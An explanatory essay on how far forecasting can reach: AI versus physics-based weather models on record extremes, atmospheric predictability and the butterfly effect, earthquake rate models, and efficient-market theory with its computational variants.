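Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested whether AI models trained on past weather fail when the weather does something new. They identified every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke the local record for that month, measured over 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, counting each place and time separately. Over all days, most of the AI models forecast temperature better than ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast, but on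 the records ECMWF's forecast was better at nearly every lead time for heat, cold and wind. The AI models' errors also grew with the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a ceiling at each place. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

The models in that test produced one forecast each and were trained to minimise squared or absolute error, which favours a middle value among the possible outcomes. Suppose today's information implies an average of 38 degrees for tomorrow, with a standard deviation of 2, and the record is 40. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 38. If the record is broken, that forecast is too low by 2 degrees plus the margin above the record, even though nobody with the same information could have chosen a better number. ECMWF's single run behaves more like one draw from the possible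 outcomes, so it sometimes reaches the extreme but has larger errors on ordinary days.

Ensembles avoid the problem because they can give the probability of a record. Wessel and colleagues found that 39 to 45 per cent of heat records in 2022, depending on the lead time, were hotter than every member of the raw ECMWF ensemble. The figure for WeatherNext 2 was 9 to 17 per cent. The statistical correction lowered ECMWF's figure to 9 to 16 per cent, but the AI ensembles still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms.

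*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's ensemble. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34 per cent better for heat records and 34 to 41 per cent better for cold records. Ten days ahead, their advantage was only 2 to 10 per cent for heat and 9 to 17 per cent for cold. Results for wind were mixed, and the smallest AI model scored 29 per cent worse than ECMWF's ensemble two days ahead.

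About 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's improvement in heat forecasts two days ahead came from cases in which no record fell, so almost all of it was due to fewer false alarms. The results also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues found that heat records happened 48 per cent more often than the ECMWF ensemble predicted. Van Velthoven and colleagues, who used a different dataset and a much higher threshold, found that the ensemble predicted extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred, though only 28 cases passed that threshold.

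Even AI models that produce a single forecast may contain more information than their raw output shows. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) converted each model's output into probabilities in the same way and found the AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, the most informative about extremes in most settings. These studies undermine the claim that AI models in general cannot forecast beyond past records. But a local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in a model's training data, so none of the studies tests conditions that are new to the whole planet.

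### Where the two-week figure came from

The comparisons of record-breaking weather extend only ten days ahead, short of the two weeks often given as the limit of weather forecasting. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the two-week figure to the computer model that Jule Charney and colleagues described in 1966, in which errors doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks.

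Lorenz's 1969 argument gave a reason to think the limit is intrinsic. However, his model left out friction and the processes that build large storms, so it is more useful for illustrating the idea than for estimating the limit in the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim note that Lorenz later accepted this criticism.

More realistic models have given somewhat longer limits. In one study, cutting the errors in today's starting conditions tenfold extended useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In other studies, errors stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging an ensemble of forecasts cancels some of the random error, which can extend skill to about 23 days.

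### Starting conditions chosen with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim asked whether a better starting state could carry a forecast past these limits. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned from weather between 1979 and 2015, in a version with cells one degree wide. The experiment worked backwards from what had happened:

1. Start GraphCast from the ERA5 estimate of the weather at some moment in 2020 and run a two-day forecast.
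2. Compare the forecast with the weather that followed, and calculate how a small change in each starting value would change the error.
3. Adjust the starting values slightly to reduce the error, and repeat up to 100 times.
4. Lengthen the forecast by three days and continue from the improved starting state.

They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of the year, and forecast up to 14 days ahead. Ten days ahead, the adjusted forecasts had on average 86 per cent less squared error than forecasts from the original starting states. The improvement ranged from 77 to 91 per cent.

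For 61 of the starting dates, Vonich and Hakim calculated to more digits and lengthened the window to 32 days. These forecasts were about as accurate after 15 days as ordinary ones after five. They measured how long the forecasts stayed useful with the anomaly correlation, which compares the forecast and observed departures from the normal weather for the date. Forecasters usually call a forecast useful while this correlation is above 0.6. For the large-scale pressure pattern about five kilometres up, it stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and remained statistically better than the ordinary forecast's for 33 days.

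The optimisation used the weather it was supposed to predict, so these were not forecasts in the ordinary sense. All 27.5 days lie inside the 32-day optimisation window. The forecasts that Vonich and Hakim adjusted over 14 days kept an advantage after day 14, but their errors then grew at the usual rate, and the advantage had gone by about day 30. Anyone who had those 14 days of observations could start a new forecast on day 14 and do better than the adjusted ones.

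Matching a record after the fact can prove very little in a chaotic system. In the baker's map, every left-right record has a starting position that produces it, even a record copied from coin tosses. Measuring the starting position to within 0.001 fixes only about the first ten steps, so someone who already knew the rest of the record could pick a starting position that agrees with both the measurement and the record.

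GraphCast is less flexible than this, and Vonich and Hakim give several reasons to think their corrections are physically meaningful. The corrections were about as large as the errors that weather services expect in their estimates of the atmosphere. On average they strengthened the overturning circulation of the tropics, which balloon measurements suggest is too weak in ERA5. Twelve cases that used a different reconstruction of past weather gave similar results. Running the optimisation ten times longer hardly helped, so it seems to have reached a real limit.

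Applying the average correction to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent. Nearly all the gain came from corrections specific to each date, and for temperature and wind these had mostly changed within a day or two. A forecaster would have to find each correction without knowing the future, and Vonich and Hakim have no method for that.

They also fed the adjusted starting states into Huawei's Pangu-Weather, which has a different design from GraphCast. If the adjustments simply made the estimate of the atmosphere more accurate, any good model should benefit from them. Four days ahead, the adjustments reduced GraphCast's error by 62 per cent but Pangu-Weather's by only 21 per cent, which was Pangu-Weather's largest gain. Some of its forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather could use only one of the two starting snapshots and needed it on a finer grid, so the test may understate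 how much of the improvement carried over. Still, much of GraphCast's improvement probably comes from errors in the adjusted starting states that cancel the model's own errors. An earlier study found comparable gains in both models, but it covered a single heatwave, and the larger sample did not show the same result.

The experiment shows that GraphCast can track the real large-scale weather for almost four weeks from some plausible starting states. Vonich and Hakim argue that the atmosphere must therefore be predictable at large scales for at least that long, because if the intrinsic limit were two weeks, no imperfect starting state should give an accurate forecast so far ahead. Their argument assumes that errors grow in GraphCast as they do in the atmosphere.

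### The missing butterfly effect

Selz and Craig (2023) had already found a reason to doubt this assumption. They ran Pangu-Weather several times from almost identical starting states, and the differences grew only slowly. In 2026 they extended the test to six AI models. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* compares these with ICON, a German physics-based model. For one date in June 2021, they ran five forecasts from starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty about the atmosphere.

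In ICON, with cells 2.5 kilometres wide, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly where it was raining heavily. After two days the growth slowed to doubling about once a day. Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora showed only the slow growth. GraphCast and some others showed fast growth at first, but the differences were scattered noise from the graphics chips' arithmetic. In two models the noise disappeared when Selz and Craig used ordinary processors.

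They then reduced the differences between the forecasts' starting conditions from the usual uncertainty to a thousandth of it and measured how long the forecasts stayed close together. In coarser versions of ICON, each reduction lengthened the forecast by less, until it stopped lengthening at about 12 to 13 days. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, each reduction added as much time as the last, so those models imply no limit to forecast length. GraphCast levelled off at about 15 days, or 17 on an ordinary processor, because of noise in the model.

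Selz and Craig trust the physics-based model on how fast tiny differences grow, and they blame the training data for the neural network's different result. Reconstructions such as ERA5 have errors about a thousand times larger than the differences in the experiment, so a network trained on them had no examples of how such small differences grow. A test on one date cannot settle the exact limit, but *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found the same weakness in four newer AI models that produce ensembles. Errors in those models spread to larger scales, but the smallest errors did not grow fast enough at first.

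### Why leaving out detail can help

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, think that the missing butterfly effect and the accuracy of AI forecasts have the same cause. Their first clue came from comparing two otherwise identical networks, one trained to predict the weather a day ahead and the other to predict it a day earlier. The forward network had a useful range of 9.1 days, and the backward network 6.5 days.

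Friction and mixing smooth out differences in the atmosphere as time passes, so running its equations backwards makes even tiny errors grow rapidly. The backward network should therefore have failed almost at once. Because it can step backwards for 6.5 days, it must have learned a system in which errors grow more slowly in reverse than they do in the real atmosphere.

To find out why, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used Lorenz 96, a set of equations that imitates weather at two scales. Eight slow variables represent the large-scale circulation, and 256 fast ones represent small-scale motion. They trained 12 networks of the same design, half to predict forwards in time and half backwards. Some were trained on only the slow variables and others on all the variables. The time between training snapshots also varied.

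Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, behaved like AI weather models. They forecast well, could also predict the past, and showed no butterfly effect. Networks given every variable at every time step behaved like the true equations, in that tiny errors grew rapidly and backward predictions diverged, but their forecasts of the slow variables had about seven times the error.

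In the full system, an error in the fast variables soon spreads to the slow ones. A network trained without the fast variables makes no errors in them. It learns their average effect on the slow variables, and errors in its slow variables grew at about an eighth of the true rate. Physics-based weather models also approximate processes smaller than their grid cells, but they use hand-written formulas, which are a leading source of error.

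Extra information cannot make a perfect forecaster less accurate. The networks given every variable did worse because they were imperfect and had to use their own output as input, so their errors in the fast variables spread to the slow ones. Leaving out the fast variables turns their effect on a particular day into irreducible noise, but this can add less error than forecasting them badly.

Pangu-Weather consists of four networks, which step the forecast forward by 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one alone, the useful forecast range fell from 9.3 days for the 24-hour network to 2.0 days for the 1-hour network. Tiny differences between forecasts also grew faster with shorter steps, which is closer to how they grow in a physics-based model.

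A simpler explanation for the shorter range is that the 1-hour network has to run 24 times for each day of the forecast, and every run adds error. Pangu-Weather's developers intended the short steps only to fill the gaps between long ones, because accuracy falls as the step shrinks. The 1-hour network also produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains, which is a sign of unphysical behaviour. In the Lorenz 96 results, though, networks given only the slow variables mostly kept their slow error growth even with the shortest step, so taking more steps doesn't by itself produce a butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim to have restored the real butterfly effect in Pangu-Weather, because ERA5 lacks the small scales where it begins.

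Their explanation also bears on older estimates of how much data a forecaster needs. Lorenz doubted that anyone could forecast the weather from past records alone, and one later estimate put the requirement at $10^{30}$ years of data, whereas today's models learned from about 40 years. The old estimates assumed that a forecaster would search the past for a nearly identical state of the whole atmosphere and predict that the same weather would follow. A network can instead learn a smooth rule from many partly similar cases, including weather from other regions, and it doesn't have to match the small scales. The estimates therefore apply only to forecasting by matching whole past states.

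These results don't settle whether the atmosphere has an intrinsic limit of predictability. Selz and others estimated earlier that the butterfly effect becomes the main source of forecast error only when errors in the starting conditions fall to about a tenth of today's. Until then, models with and without the effect can forecast equally well, so the success of AI models isn't evidence either way. Vonich and Hakim suspect that small-scale errors have little influence on large-scale weather, which would make the effect's absence from AI models harmless. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also note that disagreeing with a physics-based model doesn't prove an AI model wrong. But the AI models' training data could not show how tiny errors grow, so their behavior is weak evidence about that growth, and the physics-based evidence for a limit is stronger. Real-time forecasts that kept their skill for three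 or four weeks would change that assessment.

### Earthquakes

Weather forecasters can measure the atmosphere and correct their forecasts every few hours, but nobody can measure the stress and strength along a fault deep underground in comparable detail. The US Geological Survey requires an earthquake prediction to give the date and time, the location and the magnitude. It says that no scientist has predicted a major earthquake and that it doesn't expect to learn how in the foreseeable future.

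What seismologists can forecast are rates. In most regions, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each whole step up in magnitude, so a count of small ones gives an estimate of how often large ones should occur. Aftershocks fade roughly in inverse proportion to time: if there are 100 on the first day, there will be about ten on the tenth. The standard forecasting model, known as ETAS, combines these regularities by letting every earthquake trigger others. The expected rate at time $t$ is

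$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \frac{K\,10^{\alpha(m_i - m_0)}}{(t - t_i + c)^{p}}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the background rate, $t_i$ and $m_i$ are the times and magnitudes of past earthquakes, $m_0$ is the smallest magnitude in the catalogue, and the other constants come from fitting the model to past data. When $p$ is near 1, the triggered rate falls as just described.

Neural networks have not clearly improved on simpler earthquake models. In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a network with 13,451 parameters to predict where aftershocks would occur. A year later Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched it with a two-parameter model. In 2023 Kelian Dascher-Cousineau and colleagues reported that their network beat ETAS, the standard statistical model of aftershocks, in Southern California when trained on more than 10,000 earthquakes. But *EarthquakeNPP* (2024), a benchmark by Samuel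 Stockman, Daniel Lawson and Maximilian Werner, tested neural models on Californian records from 1971 to 2021 and found that none beat ETAS at forecasting either the timing or the location of earthquakes.

A better model of earthquake rates would still not predict the size of the next earthquake. ETAS draws each magnitude at random from the same distribution, regardless of earlier earthquakes, so it cannot predict which small earthquake will grow into a large one. Its forecasts can be informative even though a disaster rarely follows. If a cluster of small earthquakes raised the chance of a large one in the coming week from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the risk would be a hundred times higher, but 99 out of 100 evacuations would turn out to be unnecessary.

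## The efficient-market argument, premise by premise

Unlike earthquakes, share prices respond to forecasts. If traders expect a price to rise tomorrow, they buy today, which raises the price until no expected gain is left. Economists conclude that nobody can profit from forecasts based on information already available to traders. The argument combines a short proof with several assumptions about real markets, all of which critics have challenged.

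### Why a well-informed price is unforecastable

In 1900 the French mathematician Louis Bachelier proposed that speculation is a fair game, in which the speculator's expected profit is zero. Economists ignored his work for sixty years, according to *Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970), the survey that gave efficient-market theory its standard form. In 1953 the statistician Maurice Kendall found that British share prices and American cotton and wheat prices changed from week to week almost as if a "Demon of Chance" were drawing the changes at random. The first rigorous explanation came in 1965, when the economist Paul Samuelson, in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*, derived the randomness from the assumption that traders anticipate prices well.

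The core of the proof takes one line. Suppose that an asset will be worth $V$ dollars on some future date and that traders want no reward for waiting or for bearing risk. Today's price is then the expected value of $V$ given the information set, $P_t = E[V \mid I_t]$. By tomorrow the information set will have grown to $I_{t+1}$, so

$$E[P_{t+1} \mid I_t] = E\big[\,E[V \mid I_{t+1}] \,\big|\, I_t\big] = E[V \mid I_t] = P_t.$$

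The middle step holds because the average of tomorrow's estimates, taken over all the news that might arrive, must equal today's estimate. If it were higher, today's estimate would be too low. The price is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value.

Suppose a contract pays 100 dollars if a regulator approves a drug. Approval has a 50 per cent chance, so the contract costs 50 dollars. Tomorrow an advisory committee votes, and either result is equally likely. A vote in favour would raise the chance of approval to 80 per cent and a vote against would lower it to 20 per cent, so the price will move to 80 or 20 dollars, and its expected value is still 50. If traders learn today that a favourable vote is 75 per cent likely, the chance of approval becomes $0.75 \times 80 + 0.25 \times 20 = 65$ per cent, and the price goes to 65 dollars at once. It will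 then probably rise by 15 dollars but may fall by 45, so the expected change is still zero. A forecast that gets the direction right three times out of four can therefore be worth nothing to a trader.

The proof holds even if $V$ follows a pattern. Suppose that wheat normally costs 100 dollars and that any gap from this price halves each month. If wheat costs 108 dollars today, the forecast is 104 for next month and 102 for the month after, so a contract for delivery in two months costs 102 dollars now. If a surprise leaves wheat at 108 next month instead of 104, the contract rises to 104, and if wheat falls to 100, the contract falls to 100. Changes in the contract's price can't be forecast, even though the price of wheat partly can, because traders have already used the pattern to set the contract's price. A share price can be unforecastable in the same way even when the company's business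 is highly regular.

### Random walks, martingales and efficient markets

Samuelson's proof was about martingales, though people often credit him with proving that prices follow a random walk. In *Samuelson Interview* (Merton, 2018), he said he had "never believed in the true random walk". A true random walk can wander any distance, so a pea would eventually sell for as much as a Cadillac.

In a random walk, successive changes are independent, so past changes don't help predict the next one, including its likely size. A martingale requires only that the next change be zero on average. Large moves in real prices cluster, which rules out a random walk but not a martingale, and Fama concluded that this clustering does not contradict market efficiency.

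In an efficient market, prices reflect a given set of information, so trading on that information earns no more than the fair reward for risk. Such prices need not form a martingale. If investors want 8 per cent a year for holding a risky share that pays no dividend, a price of 100 dollars has to rise to 108 on average. Conversely, if an exchange set a share's price by tossing a coin each day, the price would follow a random walk, but the market would be inefficient because anyone who followed the company's dividends could buy whenever the price was low compared with them.

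*Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks* (Lo and MacKinlay, 1988) tested US shares over 1,216 weeks from 1962 to 1985. If weekly returns have variance $\sigma^2$ and each has a correlation $\rho$ with the one before, the variance of two-week returns is $2\sigma^2(1+\rho)$. The ratio of this variance to $2\sigma^2$ is $1+\rho$, which equals 1 if successive returns are uncorrelated. For an index that weights every company equally, the ratio was 1.30, which implies a correlation of about 0.30. Last week's return therefore accounted for about 9 per cent of the variance of this week's. The test allows for changing volatility, so the clustering of large moves does not explain the result.

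The correlation was 0.42 for the smallest fifth of companies and 0.14 for the largest fifth. For single companies it averaged about −0.03, probably because news about each company hides a common pattern that appears when an index averages many companies. Some small companies' shares trade rarely, so their recorded prices react late to general news, but Lo and MacKinlay calculated that this delay would produce a correlation of only 0.02 if a tenth of shares went untraded each day, and only 0.17 even if half did.

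These results contradict both the random walk and a martingale with steady growth. But Lo and MacKinlay did not conclude that the market was inefficient, because economists had shown in the 1970s that prices set by rational investors need not form a martingale. Whether the market was inefficient depends on why traders left the correlation in place.

### What information, and what else the argument assumes

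Fama distinguished three forms of market efficiency by the information each covers. The weak form covers only past prices, so nobody can earn more than the fair reward by studying price charts. The semi-strong form covers all public information, such as earnings announcements, and the strong form adds private information. A market that is efficient in the strong form is also efficient in the other two, since nobody can do better with less information. If a committee member in the drug example knows that colleagues will vote in favour, they can buy at 50 dollars and sell at 80. The market is then not efficient in the strong form, even if no outsider can forecast the price. In 1970 Fama found no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms and limited evidence against the strong form, but called the hypothesis extreme and did not expect it to be literally true.

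Fama also listed three conditions that would guarantee efficiency: trading is free, information is free, and everyone agrees on what the information implies. No real market meets them, but a market is still efficient if enough traders have the information, interpret it correctly, and can trade on it cheaply and in large amounts. For returns to be unforecastable as well, the reward investors demand for bearing risk must stay constant.

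### Who pays for the information

In 1980 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that if prices already reflected all information, nobody would have a reason to gather it, so prices could not reflect it.

A share will be worth either 110 or 90 dollars tomorrow, with equal probability. A trader can find out which by spending 2 dollars on research for each share traded. Other traders buy or sell at random for reasons of their own, such as needing cash. Dealers cannot tell the two groups apart, and competition forces them to trade at the share's expected value given each order they receive. Let $\mu$ be the fraction of orders that come from researchers. If the share is worth 110, an order is a purchase with probability $(1+\mu)/2$, and if it is worth 90, with probability $(1-\mu)/2$. A dealer who receives an order to buy therefore charges

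$$\frac{1+\mu}{2}\times 110 + \frac{1-\mu}{2}\times 90 = 100 + 10\mu.$$

A researcher who buys a share worth 110 gains $10(1-\mu)$ before paying for the research. If every order came from a researcher, the price would be 110 and each researcher would lose the 2 dollars spent on research. If nobody did research, the price would be 100 and the first researcher would gain nearly 10 dollars after spending 2. Traders take up research until $10(1-\mu) = 2$, which gives $\mu = 0.8$. The price is then 108 after a buy order and 92 after a sell order.

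An outsider cannot profit from these prices. After an order to buy, the share is worth 110 dollars with probability 0.9 and 90 with probability 0.1, so its expected value is 108, the same as its price. Researchers gain 2 dollars a share, just enough to pay for their research, and the random traders lose 8 dollars a share. If research cost 1 dollar instead of 2, $\mu$ would rise to 0.9 and the price after a purchase to 109. Prices become more accurate as research gets cheaper, but they are exact only when research is free.

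The model only works if some traders keep losing money. *A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2009) summarises research suggesting that uninformed traders can survive in limited numbers, even though informed traders exploit them. *Asset Pricing under Computational Complexity* (Bossaerts, Bowman and colleagues, 2018) also describes experimental evidence for the paradox. In laboratory markets where each participant held a piece of the relevant information, prices combined the pieces so well that participants refused to pay for information.

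Defenders of efficiency can accept Grossman and Stiglitz's conclusion if they weaken the definition of an efficient market to one where traders exploit information only until more research would cost as much as it earned. The market in the model is efficient in this sense, but a trader who could do the same research for 50 cents would keep 1.50 dollars a share. A trained model that analysed companies more cheaply than its competitors could therefore earn a steady profit, as long as it traded too little to move the price.

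### Trading cheaply and in size

Returns can be forecastable in an efficient market if trading on the forecast costs more than it earns. If traders can forecast a rise of 0.05 per cent but buying and selling costs 0.1 per cent, nobody will act on the forecast and the pattern will remain. Fama reports tests of a rule that buys a share once it has risen by a set percentage from a low and sells once it has fallen by the same percentage from a high. When the percentage was around 1, the rule beat holding the shares, before costs. But it traded so often that fees of about 0.1 per cent for each purchase and sale, the minimum even for members of the New York Stock Exchange, wiped out its advantage.

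Correcting a larger pricing error can be risky. Suppose that two shares are claims on the same profits, but one costs 100 dollars and the other 110. A trader can buy the cheap one and sell the expensive one short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later. When the prices meet, the trader gains 10 dollars. But if the gap first widens to 30 dollars, the trader has lost 20 dollars on paper, and clients or lenders may demand their money back just when the trade has become most attractive. A trader who fears this will take a small position or none, so the gap can last.

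Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage. Hasanhodzic and colleagues cite work from 1990 and 1991 showing that some uninformed traders can push prices away from their proper values for long periods, even when informed traders are present. Closed-end funds, which hold a portfolio of shares and issue a fixed number of their own, often trade well below the value of their holdings. In the interview with Merton, Samuelson recalled reviewing *Beat the Market*, co-written by Edward Thorp, who had also worked on predicting roulette. The book made money-making sound easy, and Samuelson objected that no hedge is perfect and there is always some way to lose.

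Limits to arbitrage may explain why Samuelson called the stock market "micro efficient" but "macro inefficient". If you think one oil company is too expensive, you can sell its shares short and buy a competitor's, which cancels most of the risk from changes in the oil price. If you think the whole market is too expensive, there is nothing similar to buy. *One Simple Test of Samuelson's Dictum for the Stock Market* finds some support for Samuelson's claim in data on US companies that had survived since 1926.

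Prices can be wrong even when no one can easily profit from the error. A forecaster may be right that a price is too high and still not know when it will fall.

### A changing reward for risk

The proof assumed that traders want no reward for waiting or for risk. Merton (1985), in *On the Current State of the Stock Market Rationality Hypothesis*, defines the rational price of a share as the expected present value of the cash it will pay out, discounted at the rate of return that investors demand. If this rate is constant, returns above it are still unforecastable, a case that Samuelson's paper also covers.

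The return that investors demand may change, however. If they expect a share to be worth 110 dollars in a year and demand 5 per cent, its price today is about 105 dollars. If a financial crisis makes them more nervous and they demand 15 per cent, the price falls to about 96 dollars, although they still expect the share to be worth 110 in a year. The predictable return has risen, but it compensates investors for holding shares in a crisis. Lo and MacKinlay cite a finding by Fama and Kenneth French that past returns predict 25 to 40 per cent of the variation in returns over long periods. A changing reward for risk is one possible explanation.

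This makes efficiency hard to test. Suppose a strategy earned 4 per cent a year more than the market. Either traders overlooked an opportunity, or the strategy carried a risk for which 4 per cent is fair compensation. To decide, a researcher needs a model of the fair return for each risk, so every test of efficiency is also a test of that model. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem. Fama acknowledged in 1970 that the results of such tests depend partly on the assumed model. *Fads, Martingales, and Market Efficiency* (1988) likewise discusses competing explanations for forecastable returns, one of which is that speculative fads make prices overreact.

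Despite this problem, some explanations are more plausible than others. Suppose that Lo and MacKinlay's index returns 0.3 per cent in an average week, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If one week's return is 4 points below average, a correlation of 0.3 between successive weeks implies that the next week's expected return is 1.2 points below average, a loss of 0.9 per cent. Investors might accept an expected loss on an asset that insures them against other losses, but they are unlikely to accept one on a broad index of shares. Trading costs are a more likely reason for the correlation, since it was strongest among small companies, whose shares are usually expensive to trade.

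Later data support this view. *An investigation into multivariate variance ratio statistics* (Hong, Linton and Zhang, 2015) extended the tests to 2013 and found that allowing for a changing risk premium made little difference. The predictability had weakened. In data from 1994 to 2013, tests based on a portfolio's own past returns no longer rejected the random walk for medium-sized or large companies, but a broader test that also used the other portfolios' past returns still did.

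### Interpreting information takes computation

Traders often disagree about what a piece of news means. Fama argued that disagreement does not make a market inefficient unless some investors can consistently judge the news better than market prices reflect it. Bossaerts and colleagues tested a case in which some people could, using the knapsack problem, where people look for the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Checking the value and weight of a proposed set is easy, but finding the best set may take a long search.

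Participants traded 10 or 12 securities, one for each item, and a security paid a dollar if its item belonged to the best set. Everyone knew all the values and weights and had a program for trying out sets. The prices still implied poor solutions, worse than the average trader's own, and traders who came close to the right answer earned more. Prices were less accurate for harder problems, but not for problems that just had more possible sets. The market failed to reflect information that every participant had because too few had worked out what it implied. But 12 items have only 4,096 possible sets, which a computer could check instantly, so the experiment shows what can happen when the traders involved find valuation hard, not how often this happens on real exchanges.

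Maymin (2010) makes the much more general claim stated in the paper's title, *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P. Maymin argues that a computer can quickly check whether a trading rule would have made money, but that the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the data. Maymin concludes that if P differs from NP, traders will fall further behind in searching those rules, and markets will become less efficient, as price records lengthen.

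A rule in this argument specifies whether to hold the asset after each possible pattern of the last $t$ rises and falls. Three days have eight possible patterns, which makes $2^8 = 256$ rules. You can still find the most profitable rule in one pass through the data by adding up the returns that followed each pattern and holding the asset after those with a positive total. Maymin acknowledges that a market with one asset could therefore be efficient even if P differs from NP. To make the search hard, Maymin adds more assets and a fixed budget, which turns it into a knapsack problem.

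This difficulty is less serious than it sounds. Knapsack problems are hard only when the numbers in them have many digits. With 5,000 possible purchases and a budget of a million dollars, counted in whole dollars, a standard method takes about 5 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Maymin also has to assume that traders look back over longer stretches as the record grows, such as a twentieth of its length. In a record of 10,000 days, that is 500 days. Almost no pattern that long would occur twice, so even the fastest computer could not learn from the record what usually follows it.

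The difficulty of searching for patterns in past prices doesn't imply that any exist. If price changes were tosses of a fair coin, the market would be weak-form efficient whether or not P equals NP.

To argue the converse, Maymin proposes "programming" the market. A trader would translate a hard logical puzzle into a set of linked buy and sell orders. If there were a profitable way to fill the orders, an efficient market would find it and so solve the puzzle. The scheme needs orders that cancel one another across three securities, which exchanges did not offer. More importantly, offering a reward for a solution does not mean the market can find one. A reader commenting on Quantum Pontiff's *Efficient markets and P vs. NP* points out that someone could also issue a security that pays extra if a certain computer program ever stops. Since no general method can determine which programs stop,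 no market could price all such securities correctly.

Maymin's evidence comes from one strategy, momentum, which means buying the shares that have recently risen most and selling those that have done worst. It returned −6.56 per cent in 1927–1940, 3.65 per cent in 1941–1965 and 5.10 per cent in 1965–1989, while the database of share prices grew from 125,000 entries to 1.75 million. The three periods differ in many other ways, so these figures cannot show that more data caused the higher returns. The weekly correlation that Lo and MacKinlay found weakened as the record grew. Maymin's prediction concerns patterns that nobody has discovered yet, so this weakening doesn't refute it, but for the same reason the prediction is very hard to test.

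A sequel, *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026), argues that firms can reliably detect cheating on price-fixing agreements only if P equals NP. It warns that AI, by making such problems easier in practice, will make markets efficient but collusive. Its claim that markets cannot be both efficient and competitive relies on the 2010 result and shares its weaknesses.

### Efficient for whom

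Hasanhodzic and colleagues had made a more modest proposal a year before Maymin. They call a market efficient with respect to given resources, such as memory or computing time, if no strategy that uses only those resources can make a profit. A market can therefore be efficient for one trader and not for another. For example, a price might move up or down by one dollar a day. In each three-day cycle, fair coin tosses decide the first two moves, and the third is up if the first two were the same and down if they differed. To a trader who remembers only the previous day's move, every move looks like a fair coin toss. A trader who remembers two days can predict every third move and guess the others correctly half the time, and so is right two thirds of the time overall. Fama had used the same pattern in 1970 to show that returns can be uncorrelated and still forecastable. Hasanhodzic and colleagues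 prove that for any length of memory there is a market that is efficient for traders with that memory but not for those who remember one day more.

They also model how trading changes the pattern. Buying lowers that day's return by one unit and selling raises it by one, so a correct forecast shrinks the move and a wrong one enlarges it. Consider the returns −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 2, repeated forever. A trader who remembers two days sees that −1 followed by 1 leads to −1 twice in each cycle and to 2 once, and so sells every time. This is wrong once per cycle, but the trader can forecast the other six days correctly. After these trades, the six correctly forecast returns are zero and the seventh has risen from 2 to 3. A trader now has to remember six days to predict the jump. In other examples, the best strategy for traders with short memories produced bubbles, in which some returns grew much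 larger. In some markets, a trader with a long memory earns more if a trader with a short memory has traded first. The model leaves out trading costs, and its traders act one after another instead of simultaneously.

Allan Timmermann and Clive Granger gave a broader definition in 2004. They define a market's efficiency relative to an information set, a set of forecasting models and a set of search technologies, which are ways of choosing among the models. One such technology is to fit many models to old data and keep the one that does best on newer data. The market is efficient if nobody can use that information, those models and those technologies to make trades that earn an economic profit, which is what remains after costs and a fair reward for risk.

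Under this definition, the market of the 1970s could have been efficient even if a neural network built today would have made money in it, because no trader then had such a network or a computer that could train it. But someone could also use the definition to explain away any profit by saying that the winner must have had a better model. To test efficiency fairly, a researcher has to decide in advance which models and search methods traders had at the time, then check whether those could have made money.

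*How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency* (2025) argues that a market's efficiency depends on the models available to its traders. A newly trained model may not be among the models for which the market was efficient, so the efficient-market argument sets no limit on what its first user can earn. The paper also argues that a strategy's results depend on what everyone else is using at the same time. To beat such a market, a trader has to forecast the other traders' behaviour as well.

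## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Trading on a forecast moves the price, whereas forecasting a hurricane does not change its path. The economist Ludwig von Mises drew this contrast in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, arguing that expectations cannot influence the course of nature, but a forecast about human affairs can turn out wrong because people heard it and prevented the event. A hurricane forecast can still change the number of deaths by prompting an evacuation, though it cannot change the wind speed.

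### A rise that traders buy away

Suppose a share costs 100 dollars today and a model shows for certain that it will be worth 110 next Friday. If everyone has the model and believes it, nobody will sell for much less than 110 and buyers will pay nearly that much, so the price jumps to about 110 today. The forecast of Friday's price still comes true, but the 10-dollar rise that a trader could have profited from is over within minutes instead of taking until Friday.

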